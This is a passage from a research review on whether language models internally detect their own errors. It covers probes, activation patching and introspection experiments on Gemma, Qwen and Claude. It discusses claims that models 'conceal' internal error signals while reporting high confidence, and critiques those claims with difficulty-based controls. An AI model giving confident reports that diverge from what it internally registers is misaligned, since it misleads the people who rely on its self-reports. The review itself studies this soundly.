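| Probe at the end of the question, before any answer | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe has an advantage in this comparison because researchers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong, while the model gets no such training before it gives its verdict. Even so, the gap is large, and the model's verdicts on the pronoun task were worse than chance.

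### Two answers to one sum

The hidden states might contain the right answer alongside the wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for both in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave it sums such as "327+471=" and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so its next token is the hundreds digit. They trained one probe to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. They chose the 800 sums so that the model got about half of them wrong.

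From a model's internal activity, one kind of probe predicts the digit the model is about to output, and another predicts the correct digit. In the last layers, both were right more than 90% of the time. For example, the correct hundreds digit for 327 + 471 is 7. If the first probe predicts 8 and the second predicts 7, the model is probably about to make an error. Detectors built on such probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

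Sun and colleagues tested whether the second probe had learned to add the numbers itself. They trained probes on an early layer, where the probes could read most digits of the two numbers almost perfectly. A probe that could add should have found the right answer there too, but the answer only became readable in the later layers. They cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result that the model has already computed, which would make these errors slips.

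The detectors were also 80 to 90% accurate on additions within word problems. The researchers then ran a detector on the model's solutions, and it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the step. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the correct ones unchanged. So the model usually doesn't produce the right digit, even when a probe can read that digit and the model is warned about the exact step.

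The researchers themselves compare the two answers, which doesn't show that the model compares them. Charles and colleagues also made the comparison themselves in their brain study, where they decoded both the hand that pressed a key and the hand that should have.

### High confidence in wrong solutions

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about such signals, that models detect errors in their own reasoning while expressing confidence in it. Nine models solved competition-style maths problems step by step. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each solution and trained a linear probe on 100 problems to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

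| Model | Solutions correct | AUROC, cross-validated on the 100 training problems | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% | 0.76 | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53% | 0.96 | – |
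| Qwen2.5 72B | 33% | 0.98 | – |

The paper's headline figure of 0.95 comes from the 3-billion-parameter model, which is by far the best of the five tested on new problems. The median of the five is 0.81. Yuan and colleagues also report cross-validation scores, which they got by repeatedly training the probe on four fifths of the problems and testing it on the rest. These scores can be too high because the researchers also used them to choose the best layer. The smallest model's score fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on new problems, so we should be careful with the largest model's 0.98.

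That model's accuracy is also suspiciously low. It solved only 33% of the problems, fewer than much smaller models did. The settings limited each solution to 512 tokens, so many of its longer solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer. A probe could then predict many errors just by detecting unfinished text.

The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. For about 65% of wrong solutions, the confidence rating was at least 4 and the probe's error score was above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues say the model "conceals what it knows".

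The average rating of 4.55 partly reflects the reporting criterion, not just blindness to error. Nearly all of the 3B model's ratings were high, but they still separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.67. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.72. This model's reports therefore carry some information about its errors, though much less than the probe, which reached 0.95.

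On 89 problems, a probe that read only the hidden state at the end of a solution's first step predicted the 3B model's eventual errors with an AUROC of 0.79. Yuan and colleagues describe this as 98% of the performance on complete solutions, but the probe for complete solutions scored only 0.80 on these problems, far below the headline figure. On the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, the first-step score was 0.69.

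### Four attempts to use the signal

If a model's hidden states reveal its errors, that signal might help to fix them. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using it to correct errors in the 3B and 7B Qwen models, and concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

They first tried steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model writes. The probe's weights define a direction $\hat{w}$ along which hidden states look more like those of wrong solutions. The researchers subtracted the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along it:

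$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the error signal, and larger values reverse it. Accuracy rose by at most 3 percentage points on the smaller model and 4 on the larger. The strongest steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.

They then had the model write several solutions to each problem and picked the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions per problem, the results were:

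| | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| At least one solution correct | 88% | 91% |

A correct solution was nearly always available, but the probe was poor at finding it. Simply taking the most common answer worked better.

In the third attempt, the researchers prompted the model to revise its solutions. Accuracy fell by 3 points when it revised all of them and rose by just 1 point when it revised only the wrong ones. This result is weak evidence about the error signal, because the model was so bad at revising that even perfect knowledge of which solutions were wrong hardly helped.

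Finally, the researchers tried activation patching, putting hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Replacing the states outright reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new reduced it to zero because the output became incoherent. Yuan and colleagues treat this as their strongest evidence that the signal isn't causal. But a patch that disrupts the model's output this much can't show what a particular part of the hidden state does. Removing only the error direction left the 3B model at 65% and raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%. The 7B percentages fit a test of only 15 problems, in which case the rise is two more correct answers.

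These results show that the probe's direction can't easily be used to improve solutions, but the model may still use the signal. For example, it could use the signal to set its stated confidence without being able to use it to reason better.

### What the text already reveals

To show that the signal is hidden, Yuan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the words of the first step, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that step and rare elsewhere. Its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the probe. They call the difference a "concealment gap".

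A word-count classifier is a weak test of what a text reveals. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer collects 260 litres of milk a day, and the model calculates the weekly total by multiplying by 30 instead of 7. It rates its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gives an error score of 0.93. Anyone who knows that a week has seven days can see the error in the text, but a word-count classifier can't learn that fact from a small set of maths solutions.

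Stronger text classifiers come much closer to matching the probes. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard maths problems. Their text classifier used eleven features, including sentence length, the position of the final answer, and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. It scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger, while the probe scored 0.81 on both. The probe's advantage was statistically reliable but below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

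*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a model that passes its text through the same layers several times. A classifier based on word counts did at least as well as a probe of the model's internal states. Given the first 48 tokens of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the classifier picked the right one in 76% of pairs and the probe in 71%.

A fair test of concealment would be to give a capable language model the problem and the first step and ask it to predict whether the solution will succeed. If the probe still predicted this much better, it would be using information that is not evident from the text.

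### How hard the problem is

Difficulty alone can give a probe a high AUROC. Suppose a model solves an easy problem on 90% of its attempts and a hard one on 10%, and we give all attempts at the hard problem the same error score and all attempts at the easy problem the same lower score. If we pick a wrong attempt and a right one at random, the wrong one comes from the hard problem and the right one from the easy problem in 81% of pairs. In another 18%, both come from the same problem, so their scores are tied and the pair counts half. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though the score can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

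Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relationship as

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. When researchers collect one solution per problem, as Yuan and colleagues did for their main results, $\lambda$ is zero. The score then can't distinguish a probe that detects errors from one that recognises hard problems.

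In a separate check, Yuan and colleagues had models write five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions, which left 13 to 24 per model. On the 3B model, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, this gives an AUROC of about 0.65. The difference was 0.63 standard deviations on the 7B Qwen model and 0.69 on the Llama model, but only 0.13 on the 14B model. On the DeepSeek model, wrong solutions had lower error scores than right ones, though not significantly (p = .447).

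The probe therefore probably detects something about individual solutions in some models, but most of the 3B model's headline score seems to come from differences between problems. This would explain why the probe was poor at choosing among 12 solutions, since they all had the same difficulty.

Bulut points out that this check used only complete solutions, so the first-step result still has no control for difficulty. To test early signals, Bulut used a public collection of the same DeepSeek model's attempts at 128 maths problems, with 256 attempts per problem, and rebuilt another researcher's probe, which predicts success from the first four tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 across problems, but 0.50, or chance, within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions. It stayed at chance within problems at all ten points that Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens into the solution.

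A new probe, trained to ignore differences between problems, did slightly better, with an AUROC of up to 0.56. Most of the signal came from three problems. In two of these, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning.

This is strong evidence against Yuan and colleagues' interpretation that the model "knows" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed, though it isn't a direct replication of their first-step result. Bulut also tested two newer models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, with a method fixed in advance. Information about the problem alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measures of the models' early internal activity raised this to 0.85. The gain was not significant, but the uncertainty was large enough that a moderate gain remains possible.

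### Predicting errors before there is an answer

In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues trained linear probes on models' hidden states at the last token of trivia questions. These probes can't detect an error in the answer, because the model hasn't answered yet. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe predicted whether the model would answer new trivia questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.58 for the model's stated confidence. It reached 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, but did no better than chance on maths word problems.

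Such a probe can miss errors on questions the model would be expected to get right. For example, Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. This question had one of the highest predicted chances of success among those it got wrong.

Question-only probes also work on maths when researchers train them on maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted the success of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used the words of the problem. They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. As the effort rose from low to high, the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, probably because when a model reasons for longer, its success depends more on what happens after it has read the question.

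The difficulty that these probes detect is partly specific to the model. Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text, then trained each to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. (This second step adjusted the whole model, so it was not a linear probe.) The first model's average predicted chance of success was 46% on questions that only it could answer and 41% on questions that only the second could answer. The second model's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on the first's. These differences are small, but neither model should have predicted more success on its own questions if both had learned only how hard questions are in general.

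The predictions also respond to missing information. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When they put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question, this rose to 78%. Such a signal could warn of errors caused by missing information, but it would not help catch slips on easy questions.

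But difficulty doesn't explain everything. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, the probe at the answer did better than the probe at the end of the question on all three tasks, by 0.09 to 0.20. They also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one answer. This improved accuracy on all three tasks, whereas Yuan and colleagues' probe hardly helped. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model sometimes gave the right answer but didn't favour it. Orgad and colleagues defined those groups partly by the model's failures, which left a lot of room for improvement, so these gains are less impressive than they look. The overall improvement is still good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the particular answer.

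The two experiments may disagree because Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens that state the answer, while Yuan and colleagues probed the end of the solution and trained on only 100 problems. Many of Orgad and colleagues' questions also had short factual answers, and a hidden state may more readily reflect whether a fact is familiar than whether a long argument is sound.

### What a probe's success implies

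More recent experiments support the finding that probes can do better than a model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that on factual questions, a probe's estimates matched the true error rates of Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B much more closely than the models' own ratings did. But it warns that a probe can get a higher AUROC over all answers by separating questions the model can answer from those it can't.

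Researchers can guard against this by requiring a probe to outperform a classifier that is given only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms such a classifier, and that most studies omit this comparison. If a dataset combines easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training, a classifier could predict most errors by looking for "2025" in the question. The requirement is useful but a little too strict, because a model may compute how hard a question is, and this is internal information even if an outside classifier can work it out too.

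A probe that passes the test may still have found only something that tends to accompany errors, not a signal that means "I was wrong". Researchers train it on answers they have marked right or wrong, and it will use any feature that helps tell the two apart. That feature could be an unfamiliar name, a half-computed digit that differs from the one the model is about to write, or a solution that keeps backtracking. In the addition experiment, the hidden state could contain both a 7 and an 8 without any part of the model detecting that they conflict.

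In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers planted errors in the middle of a model's reasoning. A linear probe detected these errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but didn't predict whether they would make the final answer wrong. Planted errors may be easier to detect than the model's own, because they are text the model might never have written.

"Hidden error awareness" is a misleading name for what Yuan and colleagues found, because a model that endorses an error has not noticed it in the sense used for people, however well a probe predicts the error. Some of their signal probably does concern individual solutions, and the models' high ratings leave most of it out. But a probe can't show whether the model uses the same information when it judges its answer. Testing this requires changing the hidden states without disrupting the output and seeing whether the model's judgment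 changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma 3.

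## Does a model's verdict on its own answer draw on the internal signal?

Kumaran and colleagues traced how information passes from Gemma 3 27B's answer to its verdict on that answer, first by measuring the model's hidden states and then by changing them.

### Answering, checking and revising

For each of 7,227 trivia questions, Gemma gave an answer of a few words and chose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then received a new prompt with the question and its answer, and judged the answer Y or N. Finally, it received the question, its answer and its verdict, and gave what it believed to be the correct answer.

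The model got 75.5% of the questions right at first and 79.2% after revising. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its d′ was 1.67, so it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones nearly as well as the students in the Amsterdam experiment could tell their correct eye movements from their errors (d′ of about 1.8). Its criterion for reporting an error was even stricter than theirs. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, it would have flagged about 80% of its wrong answers and about 20% of its right ones.

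Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that weren't its own. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, invent plausible wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and showed them to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31% of these, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. When the invented answer came from an unrelated subject, it accepted only 2%.

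The comparison can't show that Gemma is biased towards its own answers, because its own wrong answers were all to questions it had failed, while most of the invented ones were to questions it could answer. For the questions it could answer, it had the information needed to identify the invented answer as wrong.

### What the newline can reveal

The verdict prompt contains the question, Gemma's answer, a line break (a "newline" token) and a request to check the answer, in that order. A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the newline can reflect the question and the whole answer but not the request. If that hidden state predicts the verdict, the model must have started to evaluate the answer before it reached the request.

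Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on the newline's hidden state at layer 30 to predict whether Gemma would output Y or N. Its AUROC was 0.99 across all questions, but that includes the easy task of separating right answers, which Gemma nearly always accepted, from wrong ones. Separating the wrong answers Gemma would flag from those it would accept is harder, and the same probe's AUROC there was 0.89. (The paper also reports 0.96, probably for a probe trained only on wrong answers.) Gemma's stated confidence and the probability of its answer together reached only 0.72.

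The verdict didn't simply follow from how probable the answer was when Gemma produced it. Among wrong answers, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted the verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while Gemma's stated confidence predicted it with an AUROC of 0.74. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma has second-order confidence, as in Fleming and Daw's model.

The paper they build on, from a month earlier, makes this more convincing. In it, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether a model works out its confidence when a prompt requests a rating, or earlier, while processing the answer, and stores the result. Six measures of the answer's probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the hidden state at the newline explained 38%.

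They then changed Gemma's hidden states to test the effect on its ratings. They computed a direction that separated the newline's hidden states on high-confidence answers from those on low-confidence answers. Adding this direction at the newline raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect peaked around layers 21 to 25. The same intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, where Gemma produces its rating, but only in later layers. It had no effect at the token right after the newline or at the colon from which Gemma had begun its answer.

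In a further test, the researchers stopped the last token of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from drawing on the newline changed about 21%. So Gemma seems to read the answer at the newline, store an evaluation there, and retrieve it when it gives a rating. But most ratings stayed the same, and the effect appeared only with a short prompt, apparently because the information could take other routes in a longer one.

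Gemma may still have been preparing for a request to judge the answer. In training text, a grade or correction often follows a question and its answer, so a model could learn to evaluate an answer before anyone asks it to.

### Restoring and removing the activity

Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching on 1,000 questions to test whether the verdict also depends on the newline. They overwrote the answer's tokens, which reduced Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and then restored one hidden state at a time. In a separate experiment, they left the answer unchanged and replaced the hidden state at one token with an average, which removed the information specific to that answer. The table gives the largest effect at each position.

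| Position | d′ after restoring only this position | d′ after removing only this position |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 (layer 15) | −0.21 (layer 22) |
| Newline after the answer | 0.89 (layer 30) | No detectable change |
| Token after the newline | No recovery | No detectable change |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 (layer 35) | 0.0 (layers 40–60) |

Restoring the newline's hidden state recovered about 74% of the lost ability to detect errors, so it contains enough information to produce most verdicts. But removing it alone changed nothing, so Gemma's verdicts don't depend on it. The last token of the answer seems to contain much of the same information. At layer 27, removing that token's hidden state reduced d′ to 0.82, and removing both reduced it to 0.31.

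These tests matter because a probe could also predict the verdict from the hidden state of the token after the newline, yet restoring that state had no effect.

Patching alone can't rule out that the restored hidden state contains only a summary of the question and answer, which later layers then evaluate. The steering experiment counts against this, at least for confidence ratings, because a single direction averaged over many questions contains no information about a particular answer.

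The results were similar in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which accepted 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Restoring the newline recovered about 70% of what it had lost. But overwriting the answer reduced Qwen's d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, so it kept more than half of its ability to detect errors without access to the answer. Its verdicts must have depended partly on how hard the question was.

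### A signal of the verdict

Kumaran and colleagues write that the newline activity contains more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does. Their main probe can't show this, because they trained it to predict Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict (how much more probable Y was than N), but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. The acceptance rates imply that the verdicts themselves correlate with correctness at about 0.44, so this probe hardly tracks errors any better than Gemma's own reports do.

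The newline activity is therefore more like the Pe, which also varies with whether people report an error, than like the ERN. A difference in activity between the wrong and right answers that Gemma accepted would be evidence of a signal like the ERN. The equivalent comparison in people is between unnoticed errors and correct responses. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes to predict the verdict, whether Gemma would change its answer, and whether its second answer would be right, but not whether its first answer was right.

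However, the probe for the second answer must also predict the correctness of the first fairly well, because it had an AUROC of 0.89 across all questions and only about 5% of answers switched between right and wrong on the second attempt. It probably predicts the first answer's correctness better than stated confidence (0.74) or the answer's probability (0.76) does. Some of this performance could come from detecting hard questions.

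Stated confidence also seems to predict what a model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence, then choose in a later prompt between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models answering without step-by-step reasoning, the ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

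This gap alone proves little. If a model answers whenever its confidence is above some level, its confidence will predict the choice almost perfectly, even if the rating is only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice, but was close to chance at predicting correctness. So the ratings contain something other than evidence about the answer. Kumaran interprets it as a readiness to commit. It could also be random error in the model's estimate of its accuracy, if the same error also affects the choice.

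In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the hidden state just after the answer predicted whether the model would later give or withhold that answer. The direction that separated these two choices was almost unrelated to the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Wrong answers that the model accepts

The best evidence of an unreported error signal in Gemma is in an appendix to the April paper. When Gemma had accepted a wrong answer and was then asked what it believed the correct answer was, it gave a different answer 26.8% of the time. It almost never did this after accepting a right answer, so the question alone doesn't explain the change.

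People did much the same in the eye-movement experiment, but they corrected nearly every error. Gemma kept most of the wrong answers it had accepted, and when it changed one, the new answer was right only about a third of the time. As a result, it corrected fewer than one in ten of the errors it had accepted.

The newline activity predicted which of these accepted errors Gemma would later change, with an AUROC of 0.87. Gemma's stated confidence, the probability of its answer and the strength of its verdict, combined, reached only 0.56. If Gemma had changed only the answers it had half rejected, a weak Y should have predicted the changes well. So these errors seem different from the half-noticed ones in the human experiments.

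The newline activity may still not mean "this answer is wrong". All the answers in this comparison were wrong, so the activity separates errors that Gemma would change from errors it would keep. It might reflect how many other answers Gemma had available. Gemma's second answers also often included some reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden, so Gemma may have detected some of the errors only while writing the second answer. The researchers didn't test whether changing the newline activity would change the revisions.

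Kumaran and colleagues also claim that the activity shows which errors the model can fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted only weakly which new answers would be right (AUROC 0.61), while predictions based on the model's outputs were no better than chance. The scores were higher for the invented wrong answers (0.81 to 0.86), but Gemma knew the right answer to most of those questions.

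### Sums that a model can do but doesn't check

A model can also have the right answer and fail to use it when checking a solution. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to judge whether solutions to word problems were valid. The problems required adding two single-digit numbers, which all four models could do perfectly.

The models often caught an error that made the solution contradict itself, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They had much more trouble when the same wrong number appeared in both the calculation and the final answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B judged both the wrong solution and its correct counterpart correctly in only 12% of pairs.

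The reason seems to be that the models checked whether the two numbers matched and didn't redo the sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdict to a few attention heads, the components that control how much one token draws on another. Some of these heads responded strongly when the digits of the two numbers matched. The researchers took the activity of six such heads from a solution with an error in only one place and put it into a run with the same error in both places. Qwen then became much better at rejecting the wrong solution. Using six randomly chosen heads didn't have that effect.

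The model checked the answer in its middle layers, but a linear probe could read the correct sum only in the higher ones. Information in a language model flows upwards through the layers, so a check in layer 12 can't use a result that first appears in layer 22, even if the model computed that result for an earlier token. When the researchers copied the hidden state from layer 22 into layer 1, Qwen's accuracy rose by about 81 percentage points.

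According to the comparison theory, the human brain avoids this problem by continuing to process the stimulus after the response. A model could do something similar by writing the sum out again, because its output then becomes input to the first layer.

The researchers planted these errors, so the models weren't judging their own answers. All four models were also very small by current standards, and larger ones may well check such sums correctly. But the experiment shows how a model can miss an error that an outside observer could detect by comparing the written number with the one in the hidden state, as Sun and colleagues did with their two probes.

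### Words placed in a model's mouth

A model could check for another kind of error by comparing what it said with what it had been about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of Claude's answer. Lindsey then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word.

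Claude usually replied that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the activity pattern for "bread" to Claude's hidden states before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the same pattern after the inserted word, while the model was processing the follow-up question, didn't have this effect. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words this way.

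The verdict therefore depended partly on activity from before the word appeared. This resembles the comparison theory of the ERN, except that Claude checked whether it had intended the word, not whether the word was right. If a model wrongly expects "Sydney" to be the capital of Australia and outputs "Sydney", the output matches the intention and passes the check. This kind of check could catch a word that someone else had inserted, or perhaps one that the model chose by chance, but not an error the model was already going to make.

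Lindsey also asked Claude whether it noticed an injected "thought". At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Detection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, while the test with inserted words worked best just past the middle. Lindsey concludes that introspection in these models relies on several separate mechanisms.

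Later experiments suggest that detecting an unusual state and identifying it are different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with large open models. The models often detected that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words.

The low detection rates may partly reflect a lack of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect such interventions. The models then detected up to 95.5% of them and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms, even for concepts that hadn't appeared in training. So a model that fails to report an internal state may still be able to learn to. Nobody has shown that such training would work for errors the model currently accepts.

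### From an unused signal to backtracking

Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning often stop partway, write "Wait" and try another approach. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to act on the kind of evaluation the team found at the newline. They cite an experiment on backtracking as possible support.

In that experiment, from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to reason at length. They fed both models text in which the reasoning model had backtracked. For each model, they averaged the hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the average over the whole text. The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means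 identical.

Adding the original model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the original model did not. So the original model already had this direction but didn't use it to backtrack, and the extra training seems to have connected it to that behaviour.

It isn't clear that the direction signals an error. Ward and colleagues didn't test whether it was more active after wrong steps than after right ones, and models also backtrack when nothing has gone wrong. Used as a probe, the direction was active through much of the text and didn't reliably predict backtracking. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. Ward and colleagues think the direction is one of several that contribute to backtracking, and they studied only one reasoning model. Kumaran and colleagues' suggestion is plausible, but this experiment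 offers it little direct support.

### When the checker knows less

Gemma revised errors it had accepted, which raises the question of what a model should do when its behaviour and its self-assessment disagree. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that giving up every conclusion its self-assessment rejects can make a system worse at correcting itself, even if the self-assessment is usually right. Epistemic akrasia means believing something while judging that one isn't justified in believing it.

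Agolli calls a system "dissociated" if a signal about the soundness of its reasoning affects which conclusions it keeps, but the system can't use that signal when assessing itself or learn how reliable the signal is.

The opposing view rests on the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's argument that you should generally heed warnings about your reasoning if they are usually right. Ignoring only the misleading warnings would be better, but it would require sensitivity to errors you had failed to detect, which she thinks people normally lack. The unreported corrections in the eye-movement experiment show that such sensitivity is possible in a simple case. Agolli argues that AI systems could also have it when handling much more complex conclusions.

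Suppose a system has reached 1,000 conclusions and received a warning about each. The warnings are correct for 900 of them, and the other 100 conclusions rest on sound reasoning. An internal signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 defective ones, and the system keeps only the conclusions with the signal. If it gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each defective one, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Giving up all 1,000 would score zero, and keeping them all would score −800.

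The self-assessment can't use this signal, but has some other evidence of its own. It judges the 140 conclusions that the system keeps as follows:

| | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |

The self-assessment is right on 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But letting it overrule the system would affect only the 101 conclusions in the bottom row, and it is wrong on 57 of those, so the score would fall from 50 to 37. A checker can be reliable overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees with the system, because those are the cases where the system has information that the checker lacks.

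The self-assessment is still useful in this example, because 44 in 101 of the conclusions it rejects are defective, compared with 1 in 39 of those it approves. Agolli therefore recommends checking rejected conclusions further, and forcing the system to withdraw them only if there is evidence that this improves its accuracy. Training a system to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree wouldn't solve the problem, because the system could learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps.

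The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on invented numbers and an unusually good signal. If the signal were present for 95 sound conclusions and 95 defective ones, keeping those conclusions would score no better than giving up every conclusion. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown any current system to be dissociated. In addition, the existing experiments measure whether answers are correct, while the argument concerns whether the reasoning was sound, and a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning.

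Gemma doesn't fit the description well. The newline activity that predicts its verdict can also drive that verdict, so its self-assessment can draw on at least part of the signal. When Gemma rejected one of its wrong answers, it changed the answer 97% of the time. The reverse of Agolli's conflict was more common, with Gemma approving a wrong answer and then changing it.

Agolli proposes testing for dissociation by changing the internal signal while keeping the warning the same. If the system is dissociated, this should change which conclusions it keeps but not how it assesses them. Changing the warning's track record should change the assessments but not which conclusions the system keeps, at least when the signal is strong. Researchers could try the first test on Gemma by altering the newline activity and measuring both its verdicts and its revisions. So far, Kumaran and colleagues have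 measured only the effect on the verdicts.

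## Which errors leave no signal inside a model?

Gemma kept nearly three quarters of the wrong answers it had accepted. Some of these errors may have left no signal inside the model. After a slip, the model still has information that conflicts with its answer. But if a model learned a false statement the same way it learned thousands of true ones, there is no obvious reason for its hidden states to differ when it repeats the false one.

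### Errors with nothing to contradict them

Suppose a model learns 1,000 facts from a reference book, and 50 of them are misprints scattered at random. If nothing else the model has read bears on these facts, no probe can separate the 50 wrong answers from the 950 right ones better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5.

In practice, falsehoods are rarely this isolated. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia was probably also trained on text saying that the country's parliament meets in Canberra, which gives it something to compare with its answer.

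Errors also cluster. Suppose 40 of the 50 misprints are in one chapter, which contains 100 facts. A probe trained on answers that researchers have marked right or wrong may learn to detect the chapter's subject. Flagging every answer from that chapter would catch 80% of the errors and wrongly flag only 6% of the right answers, for an AUROC of 0.87. But the information that the chapter is unreliable came from the researchers' marks and was never in the model. So a probe can catch errors that the model has no way of noticing, though this probe would be useless on another book.

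Guessing is different from repeating a falsehood. When a model guesses where an unknown person was born, its hidden states may show that the name is unfamiliar, so some errors caused by missing information should be easy to detect.

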